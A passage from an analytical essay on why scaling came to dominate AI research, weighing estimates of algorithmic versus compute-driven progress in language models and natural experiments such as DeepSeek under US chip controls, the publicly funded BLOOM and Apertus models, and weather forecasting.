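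The newest studies are about language models. Akhtar and others (2026), cited by Lotfi and colleagues, examined 60 benchmarks and found that leading models now routinely score close to the maximum. The usual response is to write a harder test of the same kind. Singh and others (2025), also cited by Lotfi and colleagues, found that a few companies had gained an advantage by testing models privately before appearing on a public leaderboard. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that the benchmarks that get highlighted serve "market positioning" more than scientific measurement. Many are presented as tests of general knowledge or reasoning but consist mostly of science and mathematics questions.

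This work describes how companies use benchmarks but doesn't test how benchmarks affect research. It does weaken one argument for the technical account. If firms can choose which tests they report, a string of record scores is less independent evidence that the best method won. The objection has limits, because choosing benchmarks could not have produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude, which independent mathematicians confirmed by computer.

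Lotfi and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Hao and others of 41 million papers as confirmation that research is narrowing. It found that AI tools help individual scientists produce more, while scientists as a group explore fewer themes. This finding is about AI's effect on science, so it can't explain why AI researchers chose deep learning. The publication counts are still the best evidence on that question, but Koch and Peterson's stop in 2018 and Klinger and colleagues' stop in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

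### Is a narrower field a worse one?

Even if all these measurements are right, the narrowing may not have been a mistake. A field can improve by abandoning methods that work badly, as medicine did when doctors stopped bloodletting. If decision trees and symbolic programs were worse at recognising photographs and translating sentences, researchers did well to leave them. The statistician David Donoho, whom Campolo quotes, argued that machine learning has succeeded essentially where people used shared benchmarks systematically. That may overstate the effect of benchmarks, because people are also more likely to set up a contest where they already expect progress. But even critics concede much of the point. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts that benchmarks serve industry's interests but still calls their success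 in driving progress an "undeniable fact".

One answer is that whether a method is "worse" depends on how it is scored. A decision tree that is slightly less accurate than a network may be the better choice for a hospital that has to explain its decisions, or for a school with records on only 300 pupils. A field that scores only accuracy will produce too few such methods, even if its accuracy rankings are correct. This is a good argument for keeping these methods in use, but a weaker one against scaling, because funding a small amount of work on them did not require giving up scaling.

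The other answer is that alternatives serve as insurance, because a method that looks worse today may turn out better when the hardware changes, as neural networks did. Klinger and colleagues cite a 2011 model by Daron Acemoglu in which each researcher works on the leading technology because someone else would get most of the benefit of maintaining the second-best one. These choices are sensible for each researcher but leave the field with less variety than it should have. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of support vector machines, which drew researchers away from neural networks in the 1990s because of scores that were accurate at the time.

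That example also shows that a small amount of research on alternatives may be enough insurance. Hinton, LeCun and a few collaborators kept working on neural networks while they were unfashionable, and the field switched to them within about a year of seeing the result. If older methods still get as many papers as they did in 2012, some of that insurance remains. It works better for some methods than others. A few people with a computer can develop a new algorithm for small datasets, but an idea whose advantages appear only at the scale of GPT-3 needs a sponsor willing to spend millions before any benchmark scores support it.

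## Dividing the credit between computing power and ideas

Language models improved after 2012 partly because developers used more compute and partly because they found methods that got more out of it. How much each contributed matters to both the technical and political-economy explanations. Whittaker holds that the techniques behind the advances were old and that the data and compute were new, which would be hard to maintain if new methods had produced most of the improvement. Sutton also gives compute most of the credit, so a large role for human design would count against his lesson too.

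### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually compare better ideas with more computing power by measuring the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. "Algorithm" here covers everything except the compute itself, including the network's design, the training settings and the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

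Suppose an old method needs 8 × 10^20 operations to reach a loss of 3.0 and a new method needs 2 × 10^20, a fourfold gain in efficiency. If a developer adopts the new method and also buys ten times the compute, the result is as good as the old method would achieve with 40 times the compute. Because the two factors multiply, researchers usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, where the factors add. Compute then gets ln 10 / ln 40, or 62%, of the credit, and the new method gets 38%.

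The most direct way to measure the gain from better methods is to train the old and new ones side by side. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier examples. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that newer image networks could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. Two years later Andrej Karpathy rebuilt one of LeCun's 1989 digit-reading networks at its original size and cut its errors by 60% with modern training techniques.

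### The 22,000-fold estimate

Retraining every important language model would cost far too much, so Ho and colleagues worked from published results. They analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, each tested on one of three standard collections of text, and recorded each model's date, size and amount of training text. They then added time to the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues had used at DeepMind:

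L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β, where N_eff = N·e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Here

- N and D are the real numbers of parameters and tokens, and N_eff and D_eff are what they are worth with the methods of the day;
- Y is the year of publication, and Y₀ is a reference year;
- g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods make parameters and tokens go further.

The equation leaves out the floor because the data gave a poor estimate of it. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2015 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the equation attributes the difference to better algorithms.

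In the study's preferred model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, although this figure is often quoted for 2012 to 2023. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, so the combined gain was equivalent to multiplying the original compute by about 22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, growth in compute accounts for 58% of that gain.

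The estimated gain of 22,000 is very uncertain because the 95% interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, a halving time of 14 months gives a gain of about 200, and one of 5 months gives about 3 million. Ho and colleagues call their own extrapolation naive, and every gain they saw between models in their data was below 10,000. Developers also tended to introduce new methods and bigger budgets together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this kind of bias might cut the estimate about tenfold.

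Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, a tool from game theory. A cause's Shapley value is its average contribution when the causes are added one at a time in every possible order. The table shows some of the results for perplexity, another way of expressing loss.

| Improvement | More parameters and text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
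| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

By this measure too, compute did more than algorithms, and its share grew over time.

### Taking the Transformer apart

If algorithms really became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to identify the improvements responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Neil Thompson of MIT worked on both studies, so he was testing his own earlier work.

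They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They replaced a modern component of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with an older one and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation, not after it | 1.87 |
| An optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.67 |
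| A newer way of marking each token's position | 1.44 |
| A newer function inside each unit | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

Multiplying the individual gains, along with the gain from replacing the LSTM, gives a predicted total of 21.7. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, they found a gain of only 7.9. They suggest this is like putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping in one old part therefore makes that part look worse than it was.

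They hadn't tested three other improvements, so they took estimates from the literature. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, contributed a factor of about 2, better data about 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6. Combined with the improvements they had tested, these gave a total factor of about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

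### A gain that grows with compute

The missing factor might exist only in larger models. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each family. With a floor of 1.9 subtracted, the reducible losses were

- 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM;
- 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the Transformer.

The Transformer's curve is steeper. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

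At equal loss, the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute and 0.067 and 0.093 are the scaling exponents of the LSTM and the Transformer. This factor nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

Most of the other changes had little effect on the scaling exponent. A "retro" Transformer with four of its newer components reversed had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's. Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that a better design lowers the curve without changing its slope, which seems right for these smaller changes. The Transformer, which they had not tested, was an exception.

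The other change that mattered more at larger scale was DeepMind's correction to OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The old rule wasted little compute on small models but more and more as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the correction using Hoffmann's equation. They assumed that developers had followed the old rule, but for many models it is unclear whether they had.

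They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that level the switch from LSTMs to Transformers was worth 352, the corrected rule 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. These multiply to roughly 3,360. The share of the two scale-dependent changes is

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 = (5.86 + 1.31) / 8.12 = 0.88

or 88%. The Transformer alone gets 72%. Ho and colleagues had put its gain at only about 7, or 20% of the logarithmic total. Much of the disagreement comes from their equation, which let the Transformer cut the loss by a fixed proportion and credited most other improvement to the passing of time.

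The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data might account for the difference, or the original estimate might be too high.

### How far the curves can be trusted

The largest Transformer in these experiments took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations to train, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 figure is about 65,000 times larger. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found that scaling-law estimates are hard to reproduce and that those built from small models are unreliable.

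Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, where they had data, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The 88% share from the two large changes varies less. If the remaining changes still contribute a factor of 2.6, that share is about 85% at the bottom of the range and 91% at the top.

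The choice of settings is a more serious worry, because Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might improve the LSTM's slope, and if that slope matched the Transformer's, most of the 352 would disappear. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens. LSTMs do worst late in long passages, so longer passages might have widened the gap.

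The result also depends on which model is used as the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to get about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout. The old LSTM is a weak baseline for judging recurrent networks in general, since its modernised successor, xLSTM, has done better than Transformers at equal compute.

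Neither study covers post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though these models also cost more to run. Dividing the credit for pretraining progress up to 2023 therefore leaves out much of the improvement since then.

### Why the shares are not fixed

Asking what percentage of progress came from compute has a deeper problem, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in a 1974 essay, reprinted as *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006). He was criticising attempts to measure how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. If two men each lay part of a wall, we can fairly divide the credit by counting their bricks. But if one man lays all the bricks and the other prepares the mortar, comparing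 the amounts of brick and mortar would be meaningless.

Geneticists had tried to avoid this problem by dividing up the differences between people instead. Lewontin objected that such a division describes only one population at one time. If everyone had the same genes, all the differences between people would come from their environments, however strongly genes affected the trait. Similarly, almost every large language model in 2021 was a Transformer, so the choice between Transformers and LSTMs explained almost none of the differences between them. Replacing them all with LSTMs would still have mattered a great deal. This helps to explain why better methods get only 7% of the credit for the improvement from the 2018 Transformer to GPT-3, since the largest idea, the Transformer itself, was already part of the starting point.

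As an example of the problem, the table gives the reducible losses that Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves imply at two compute budgets. The larger budget is far beyond the experiments and is only illustrative.

| | 10^16 operations | 10^22 operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

Suppose a developer starts with the small LSTM and ends with the large Transformer. If the developer changes the design first, the change removes 17% of the reducible loss, and extra compute then removes 72% of what is left. On a logarithmic scale, the design gets about 12% of the credit. If the developer adds the compute first, the compute removes 60% of the reducible loss, and changing the design then removes 42% of what is left. The design now gets 37% of the credit, even though the starting and final models are the same in both cases.

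A Shapley value would average the two orders and give the design about 25%. This is a reasonable convention, but it splits the joint effect without establishing which cause it belongs to. The share also depends on the unit. Measured by the plain fall in loss, the design gets about 22% in either order, because the gap between the methods happens to be almost the same at these two budgets. Lewontin accepted that shares are meaningful when causes add up this way everywhere, but here they don't, because the gap is larger at 10^19 operations.

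Lewontin thought geneticists should study the norm of reaction, which shows how each genotype turns out in each environment. The two scaling curves similarly show how each method performs at each compute budget. We can use them to answer practical questions, such as how much compute an LSTM would need to match a given Transformer, and the answer doesn't depend on what other laboratories were building. Lewontin's advice to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities" therefore applies to the 88%, but hardly to the measured gains of 7.9 and 29.

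### Who gained from better ideas

With these results, the technical account better explains why language models kept improving. The Transformer was a new idea that changed how much models gained from each extra operation. That weakens Whittaker's premise that the techniques were old, at least for language models after 2017. It also supports Brooks's argument that people's design choices still matter. Sutton could answer that the Transformer is the kind of design he recommended, a general one that makes good use of more compute, though his lesson doesn't explain how to find such designs.

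Researchers also did not need a giant data centre to see that the Transformer was better, so the field could have adopted it on its merits before anyone spent heavily on it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2017 compute budgets, using it was already equivalent to having about 77 times the compute. They also cite an independent estimate of 20 to 50 times for models trained with around 10^19 operations, far fewer than GPT-3 used.

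The political-economy account also gains some support, because the same published idea helped a rich laboratory far more than a poor one. At 10^16 operations, all the algorithmic progress together might amount to a factor of 20, according to Gundlach and colleagues, whereas ten years of Moore's law would give a factor of 32. At the largest computing budgets, the gains from algorithmic progress run into the thousands. Google published the Transformer for anyone to use, but a university with a few graphics chips could get only a fraction of the benefit, so open publication did less to level the competition than one might expect.

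This is evidence about who benefited, not evidence that firms chose the Transformer to widen the gap. The steeper curve would have existed whoever owned the chips. But the evidence suggests how a lead in compute could grow without anyone planning it. A firm with more compute gets more from each scale-dependent idea, and it can also test at larger scale ideas that look mediocre in small experiments. If an algorithm did worse than its rivals at 10^16 operations but better at 10^22, everyone else would have little chance of discovering its advantage.

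### When small models beat large ones

Some researchers think size itself explains less than either account implies. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) plotted performance against memory use or running time for six tasks, including finding objects in photographs, outlining structures in medical images and making predictions from tables. Performance levelled off on many of the tasks. They also report that performance varies as much among models of similar size as between models of different sizes.

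Their best examples come from outside language. Decision-tree methods predict better than neural networks from the kind of tables that companies keep, and run much faster. In one study of epilepsy, a simple statistical model predicted seizure outcomes as well as deep learning did. A robot that could serve dishes relied on a 2016 image network with 11 million parameters. These cases are convincing evidence that many useful applications don't need scale, but they do much less to explain why scaling won in language, where a model has to handle almost any subject.

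The comparison within size classes is also weaker evidence than it sounds, for the reason Lewontin gave. How much models of the same size differ depends on which models people built. If some developers train an 8-billion-parameter network carefully on good text and others train one badly, the results will vary widely, even if making any of those networks larger would improve it.

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker, who proposed the hardware lottery, argues that smaller language models now routinely beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% of the parameters. An earlier paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), gives the same examples and also reports results from a public leaderboard, where the best daily scores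 of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in about two years. Hooker credits better data and techniques that add little training compute, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or to use tools.

She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho support her in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined existing data on how well models do at particular tasks and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to know what its next model will be able to do, but models can still improve when the improvement can't be predicted.

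One reply is that a small model may have used a lot of compute. *scaling laws*, a page of notes on a personal website, says that Llama-3 8B trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. That is about 16 trillion tokens and 8 × 10^23 operations, more than twice the compute of GPT-3, which had 22 times as many parameters. Developers have a good reason to train small models this way, because they are cheaper to run. Llama-3 8B's apparent victory over scale therefore partly reflects a decision to use compute on more text rather than more parameters.

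The reply doesn't work for every example. Training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 4 × 10^24 operations, five times as many as training Llama-3 8B. Llama-3 outperformed it with less compute as well as fewer parameters, so better data or training must have made the difference. Hooker is right that a model built with an efficient recipe can outperform one trained with much more compute. But to show that scaling has stopped working, she would need to compare small and large models built with the same recipe.

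The benefit of extra text is also limited. In Hoffmann's equation, more tokens shrink the term B/D^β but leave A/N^α unchanged, so a small enough model can never catch up with a much larger one. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) similarly concludes that some small models are undertrained and would catch up with more data, but that part of what a larger model learns is something a smaller one cannot learn even with unlimited data. Hooker herself says that the gains from size are greatest for rare features of the data. She considers increasing size an inefficient way to learn a small part of the data, which may be true, but the rare cases can be the ones users will pay for.

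Small models also learn from large ones through distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on text or answers produced by a large "teacher". Hooker lists this among the techniques that reduce the need for compute, citing among other works the paper on Aya 23, the model that beat BLOOM. The student needs little training compute only because someone has already trained the teacher. A full comparison would add a share of the teacher's compute to each student's total, perhaps by dividing it among the students, but the usual counts of parameters and training operations leave it out.

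## Comparing places where chips, money or institutions differed

If chips and capital caused scaling, laboratories that had fewer chips or were not run for profit should have built AI differently. Researchers can't assign chips to laboratories at random, but they can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which events separate similar groups for reasons that have little to do with the outcome. In London in 1854, the doctor John Snow compared households that bought water from two companies. One drew its water from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage, while the other had moved its intake upstream. Both had pipes along the same streets, so their customers were much alike. Snow counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among the first company's customers and 37 among the second's.

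In John Snow's study of cholera in London, few households had chosen their water company with cholera in mind, and each house drank from only one supply. Comparisons in AI rarely meet either condition. The United States restricted chip sales to China because of what Chinese laboratories might build with the chips, so access to chips depended partly on expected progress in AI. Laboratories everywhere also read the same papers, so research in one place affects work in the others.

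### The predictions

Either account is easy to fit to a known result, so it helps to write the predictions down first. The last column of the table uses the strong form of the political-economy account, in which interests changed the choice of method as well as the speed of progress.

| Case | What was different | If scaling won on results | If scaling won because it suited its owners |
|---|---|---|---|
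| Chinese laboratories | Fewer advanced chips | They build the same kind of network, as large as their chips allow | They put their effort into methods that need little compute |
| BLOOM and Apertus | Public money, no profit motive | They scale anyway | They choose smaller or different systems that suit public aims |
| Weather forecasting | States built the field around physics | Learned models catch up, and state agencies adopt them | Firms promote learned models, and agencies keep their own methods |

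Slower progress in China wouldn't favour either account, because large models need a lot of compute under both. The accounts differ on whether people with fewer chips or other goals would still use the compute they had to enlarge the same kind of network.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. It has since expanded the controls "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Nvidia responded to the first rules with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which it could sell in China for about a year. DeepSeek, which is backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

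The company published the cost in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The widely quoted $5.6 million is thus the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price. DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the machines. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. V3 also learned from one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models during post-training, and the 5,000 chip-hours counted for that stage can hardly include training the R1 model.

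Nobody could have started from nothing and built DeepSeek's V3 for $5.6 million, but the chip-hours are still useful for comparing final training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse but took 30.84 million hours on the superior H100, 11 times as many. At six operations per parameter per token, V3 needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations and Llama about 3.8 × 10^25. Dividing these totals by the chip-hours gives roughly 340 trillion operations a second per chip for both models. DeepSeek therefore saved money mainly by needing fewer operations, although sustaining that rate on chips with slower links was also an achievement.

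### How V3 used less compute

Most of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. In most layers, a small router scores each "expert" (a separate part of the layer) for the current token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Since both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the difference in parameters used per token accounts for nearly all of the gap in compute.

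If the router keeps sending tokens to the same experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a number to each expert's score. This number affected which experts got a token, but not how much weight their outputs received. After every training step, the program lowered the number for experts that had received too many tokens and raised it for those that had received too few.

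DeepSeek also used several other methods:

- It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and allow faster calculation.
- It scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between them. Tokens have to reach experts on other chips, so this mattered especially with the H800's slow links.
- It compressed the keys and values that attention uses into a shorter list for each token, which saves memory when the model is running.
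- It trained the model to predict further tokens as well as the next one, which improved its benchmark scores.

The chip controls gave DeepSeek a strong reason to work on efficiency, and probably explain why it put so much effort into communication between chips. They can't explain the basic idea of using a mixture of experts, because Google's GShard already did so in 2020, and any firm that pays for compute benefits from needing less of it.

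Some commentators nevertheless took DeepSeek's success as evidence against scaling. Danyal Akarca, in *DeepSeek exposed a fundamental AI scaling myth*, argues that scale is not sufficient for further progress, though he accepts that intelligence needs a minimum amount of it. But DeepSeek's V3 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) finds that standard formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, close to the reported 2.8 million, and concludes that DeepSeek did not evade earlier scaling laws. The calculation makes the reported hours credible, but it doesn't establish that conclusion, because the formulas predict compute rather than performance and so can't show whether V3 got more from each operation than earlier models did.

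### Chinese laboratories kept scaling

DeepSeek used its savings to build larger models. Its engineers had endorsed "the pivotal role of scaling" in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on hardware. The table uses figures from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and compute is again estimated by the rule of six.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
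|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion (main network) | 8–16 billion | 45 trillion | 2.2–4.3 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3, a year and a half later. That is roughly a doubling each year, while Epoch AI estimated four- to fivefold annual growth for the field up to 2024. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the estimate leaves out post-training. Still, we would expect this slower growth if the chip shortage slowed scaling without changing its direction. DeepSeek puts V4-Pro about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

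V4.1-Flash fits the prediction less well. DeepSeek reports that its base model matches V4-Pro's with a third of the parameters, partly because of better data. But DeepSeek still calls the model a "new starting point for our continued scaling efforts" and acknowledges that it trails giant models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

Other Chinese laboratories pursued even larger models. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). Z.ai designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai meanwhile released a 750-billion-parameter model, which the company says matches models three or four times its size. Like DeepSeek, Z.ai was working on both efficiency and size.

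### Renting chips abroad

The shortage was never complete, because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, says chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. Kimi K3, the largest Chinese model, is therefore poor evidence of what a laboratory does without advanced chips.

On 19 November 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, introduced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a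 licence, according to Morrison Foerster.

At the rate Meta and DeepSeek achieved, repeating V3's pretraining on 750 H100s would take about five months, and repeating V4-Pro's would take more than 14. A Chinese laboratory could still train a large model abroad without crossing the threshold, but it would soon fall behind.

Within days Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips in Indonesia*. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. The forecast comes from unnamed sources, and the rule is too new to have tested it. Moonshot apparently still expects to release the same kind of model, but later. Even that delay may be temporary, since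 Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports experts' view that the restrictions hurt Chinese labs in the short term but give Beijing another reason to develop its own chips.

The rule could eventually provide a better natural experiment than the earlier controls, because it has a clear starting date and should hurt laboratories that rented chips abroad more than those that relied on chips inside China. A researcher could compare the two groups before and after that date. If the laboratories that rented abroad turned to small models or other methods, that would be good evidence that access to chips determines the direction of research. If they kept building large networks but released them later, access to chips would seem to affect only the timing.

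### Learning from American models

Distillation from American models makes the Chinese case harder to interpret. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model.

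A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. A source also told Reuters that GLM-5.5 is late partly because American companies have got better at preventing distillation. If that is true, distillation mattered a good deal to at least one laboratory, but nobody has measured how much it contributed overall.

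A Chinese model that learned from American ones gets part of its ability from American compute, so we can't tell from it how a country with few chips would have developed AI on its own. Chinese and American laboratories also compare themselves with the same rivals on the same benchmarks, which gives them a reason to build similar systems.

The controls reduced the supply of chips but didn't remove the profit motive, since Chinese laboratories are mostly companies with investors and competitors. DeepSeek's chief executive said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. China is therefore fairly good evidence that a partial shortage of chips didn't turn laboratories away from scaling, but much weaker evidence about what they would have done without commercial pressure.

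### BLOOM and Apertus

Publicly funded models come closer to testing the effect of profit. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, built BLOOM. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

| | BLOOM (2022) | Apertus (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 176 billion | 8 billion and 70 billion |
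| Training tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion |
| Operations (largest model) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Public support | Time on the French supercomputer Jean Zay, worth about €3 million | A grant of time on the Swiss supercomputer Alps |
| Purpose | A large multilingual model that outside researchers could study | An open model that respects data rights and serves many languages |
| Results | Often behind commercial models of similar size in English | Close to the best models with public data and code, behind the commercial frontier |

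Neither group had shareholders or a cloud business, and both still trained large Transformers. This counts against the idea that only profit-seeking firms choose scale. BigScience could have built many small models for particular languages, but it put most of its compute into one very large model.

BigScience did not reach that choice independently. BLOOM is almost exactly the size of GPT-3 and, like GPT-3, was trained on too little data for its size. It used about two tokens per parameter, when DeepMind's later rule called for about 20. The shared mistake suggests a common source, and BigScience's planners had consulted the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. DeepMind published its correction only in the month when BLOOM's training began. The planners were following the best published evidence, as the technical account says researchers do, but that evidence came from a company's experiments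 with its own preferred method.

BLOOM's purpose also limited the choice of what to build. An open substitute for GPT-3 had to resemble GPT-3, so the companies had in effect set the researchers' target.

The Swiss had more time to consider alternatives. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) says that the launch of Alps, with its 11,000 Nvidia chips, triggered the decision to build Apertus. This resembles the assets version of the political-economy account, in which owners of large machines back the method that uses them, except that here the owner was a public body. But the plan to build models came before the machine was working. *Technological Perspective on Digital Sovereignty* (2024) reports that when the two universities announced Alps, they said it should produce open models and make Switzerland less dependent on others.

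The Swiss developers also wanted to challenge a "rich get richer" pattern in which large companies collect data with little concern for who owns it. They therefore changed what data they collected and published the results openly, but kept the standard method for training a large model.

Shared tools may help explain why. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), the team adapted Nvidia's Megatron-LM software, and help from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE was "instrumental". BigScience had also used code based on Megatron. *Apertus* (2025) also thanks researchers at Hugging Face. A public team trying a very different method would have had to manage without most of this support, which is the kind of lock-in Hooker describes.

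These two cases are also a biased sample. Both are public bodies that built large language models, so we can't tell from them how often public funders choose scaling. A fair test would start with all public money spent on AI, including budgets that went to small medical models or symbolic systems, and measure how much of it paid for scaling.

Apertus shows that more compute doesn't guarantee better results. Training it took about twice as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3, estimated at six operations per active parameter per token, but V3 does better on standard tests. The Swiss team used every parameter for every token and accepted limits on its training data, so some of the difference may be due to the project's public aims.

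### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting had its own data, money and supercomputers long before technology companies took an interest. *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (Martin and Lin, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 American forecasters and meteorologists, eight of whom also work on AI. It contrasts "state scale", in which national agencies combine their observations into a model of the whole atmosphere, with the "entrepreneurial scale" of technology companies. More users give a search engine more data, which it can use to improve its models, but they don't usually improve a weather app's forecasts.

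Since the 1970s, weather agencies have relied on general circulation models, which use the laws of physics to calculate how air moves around the globe. The best models take hours to run on a supercomputer. Forecasts improved gradually as computers got faster and observations got better. So governments also spent decades putting more compute into the same basic method, even though they had no cloud business to support. Unlike the technology companies, they built human knowledge of the problem into the program, an approach that Sutton expects to fall behind.

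Researchers tried neural networks for weather forecasting in the 1990s, but the big change came in 2022, when Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind developed learned models of the global atmosphere. Many of their teams had no meteorologist. Google's GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute, and Huawei reported that its model was more than 10,000 times as fast as a leading physics-based one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a public agency funded by many governments, began running its own learned model alongside its physics-based one in 2025.

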